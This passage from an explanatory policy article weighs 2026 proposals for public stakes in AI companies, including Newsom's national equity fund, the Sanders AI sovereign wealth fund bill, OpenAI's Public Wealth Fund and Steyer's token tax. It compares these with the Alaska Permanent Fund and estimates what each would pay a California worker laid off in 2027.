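Newsom returned to the idea in May 2026, when he floated both universal basic income and universal basic capital in a talk at a Washington think tank, ArcaMax reported. "You cannot save democracy unless we democratize the economy," he said that week, according to The New York Times' *Giving Workers a Stake in A.I. Gains Traction* (2026). In a June 26 essay, he called for a national public equity fund that would take a major ownership position in the AI economy and use the revenue to support workers displaced by automation, according to Broadband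 Breakfast's *Gavin Newsom Proposes AI Equity Fund with Only a Few Details* (2026). The fund would be federal, so California could not create it.

Whether people could sell their stakes is unresolved. The New York Times noted that if sales were allowed, wealthy investors might buy out everyone who needed cash. But a stake that people could not sell would be of limited use in an emergency. Betsey Stevenson, a former chief economist at the US Labor Department, worried that people locked into one AI company's shares would protect that company from competition. A fund that owned many companies would mostly avoid this problem.

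California could allow withdrawals only after a serious loss of income. Australia has a similar rule for its compulsory retirement accounts. People who have received government income support for 26 weeks in a row and cannot meet basic expenses can generally take out up to A$10,000 in a year. The rule gets money to people who need it, but half a year is a long wait, and people who withdraw money have less for retirement.

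### What Alaska's fund shows

Alaska has invested part of its oil royalties in the Alaska Permanent Fund since the 1970s and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The dividend has ranged from $331 in 1984 to $3,284 in 2022, and it was $1,000 in 2025. The fund is now worth about $89 billion, or roughly $120,000 per resident. It could pay larger dividends, but the state spends most of the money it withdraws on running the government.

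In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu examined whether Alaska's dividend discourages work. They compared Alaska with a weighted combination of other states that had followed similar trends before payments began in 1982. The dividend had no clear effect on the share of people with jobs, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Some people may have worked less while others found jobs because residents had more to spend. The study suggests that a payment of this size would not cause many people to stop working, but it does not show how such a payment affects someone who has just been laid off.

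California has about 39 million residents, so paying each of them $1,000 a year would cost $39 billion. A fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would need $975 billion to cover that, or $25,000 per person. That is about two-thirds more than the $588 billion that CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, held in October 2025.

California has no comparable source of oil money. If it invested $434 million a year from the data tax and earned 5% after inflation, it would need about 97 years to reach $975 billion. With ten times as much revenue, it would still need about 51 years. The state could start paying smaller dividends sooner, but the fund would then grow more slowly.

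### AI companies' revenue and paragraph 9

Paragraph 9 of the order lets the Government Operations Agency recommend programs that redirect part of AI companies' revenue, which might seem to offer a way to finance such a fund. Reed Smith pointed out that a mandatory program could mean a state levy on AI firms.

But under paragraph 9, the money would support "beneficial deployments of AI" that companies would not pursue for profit. The preamble's examples of such goals include better government services, clean water and health. A program could pay for software that detects wildfires or give university researchers computing power. That might create some jobs, but it would not provide payments to people who had lost theirs.

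If lawmakers passed a levy, they could redirect the revenue to displaced workers. That would differ from the use Newsom asked the agency to study, and it would leave less money for public-interest AI.

### Proposals for public stakes in AI companies

National politicians and AI companies put forward larger plans in 2026. In April, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI companies and the businesses that use their products, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory." The proposal did not specify where the fund's money would come from.

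Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, connects wider ownership to an idea from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Companies above a certain size would give a fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year. If the fund kept all the shares, it would own more than a fifth of each company after ten years.

In July, Altman was reportedly proposing a smaller, fixed stake. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that leading AI companies would give 5% of their equity to a US fund.

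President Trump said on June 5 that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026). Stan (2026) noted that no legal mechanism existed for this. The federal government already owned shares in more than 20 private companies, according to The New York Times, but owning shares does not by itself send money to the public.

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, offered the most specific plan. His June bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on AI companies' stock, payable in shares. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales, according to Roll Call (2026). Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and could block decisions it considered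 harmful to the public.

Sen. Bernie Sanders also says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if AI companies lost value, which is only partly true. The government would not have paid for the shares, but a 40% fall in their value would reduce the fund from $7 trillion to $4.2 trillion and a $1,000 dividend to about $600. Many AI companies also pay shareholders little or nothing, so the fund would probably have to sell shares every year to pay the public, gradually losing the votes that came with them.

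David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, called the plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

In California, Tom Steyer, a billionaire investor who ran for governor as a Democrat, promised in *Tom's AI Plan* (Steyer, 2026) to ask voters for a Golden State Sovereign Wealth Fund. The state would have financed it with a "token tax" on business use of AI, not by taking company shares (a token is a small unit of text, often part of a word, that AI models process). The fund would have paid "direct dividends" to Californians and supported training and investment.

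By May, Steyer was putting more emphasis on jobs. In *A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era*, Steyer (2026) promised a well-paid job with benefits to every Californian affected by AI, along with expanded unemployment insurance. The token tax would have paid for work on housing, the electrical grid and wildfire prevention. This version does not mention direct dividends. A guaranteed job would help a laid-off worker far more than a small dividend, but the state would have had to decide who counted as affected by AI. Severance for AI layoffs is hard to administer for the same reason. Steyer did not reach the November runoff that Xavier Becerra won.

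### What would reach someone laid off in 2027?

The table shows what the worker with eight years' service and a $1,500 weekly wage might receive in the year of the layoff if each idea were already in force. It assumes that Altman's 5% stake would cover the same companies as the Sanders bill and pay the same 5% dividend.

| Idea | Payment in 2027 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| ESOP that bought the company at the start of 2024 | $0 to about $30,000 | The company can delay payment until 2033 |
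| ESOP set up in 2027 | Probably $0 | The shares have not vested |
| California fund of $975 billion | $1,000 | The state does not have the money |
| Data tax from the 2021 estimate, paid out immediately | $11 | The Legislature would have to pass a tax |
| Program under paragraph 9 | $0 | The money would go to AI projects |
| Sanders's fund | Just over $1,000 | Congress would have to pass the bill |
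| Altman's 5% stake | About $100 | Congress would probably have to act |
| Newsom's national fund | Unknown | Newsom has given few details |

Even $1,000 is less than one week's pay for this worker, who could collect up to $11,700 in unemployment benefits under current law. Only a well-established ESOP could provide a large sum, and the worker might not receive it for years.

Universal payments are also an expensive way to reach displaced workers. California employers announced about 137,000 job cuts from January through November 2026. If everyone in the state received $1,000, those workers would get $137 million of the $39 billion, or about 0.35%. Paying each of them $12,000 instead, the amount in New Jersey's severance formula, would cost about $1.6 billion. A $41 billion fund could pay that every year at the same 4% rate.

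California could help people sooner by spending tax revenue as it comes in. The $434 million from the data tax would be enough to give about 36,000 people $12,000 each, which is more people than the roughly 29,000 announced California job cuts that AI may have caused over those 11 months. The payments would be an ordinary tax-funded benefit that gives people no ownership, and they would end if lawmakers repealed the tax.

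A stake for everyone would reach freelance translators and graduates who have never had a job, without requiring them to prove that AI was responsible. It would also matter more if AI reduced the demand for workers for decades, because unemployment benefits run out and the taxes that finance them depend on employment. In that case, starting a fund early would be valuable even if it paid little at first.

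Newsom's national fund would combine public ownership with payments to people who lose their jobs, so those people would get a larger share of its money than they would from a dividend paid to everyone. But it would need an act of Congress, a source of shares and a rule for deciding who qualifies. Someone laid off in 2027 is much more likely to get help from severance, unemployment insurance or wage insurance, all of which California could improve without first building a fund.
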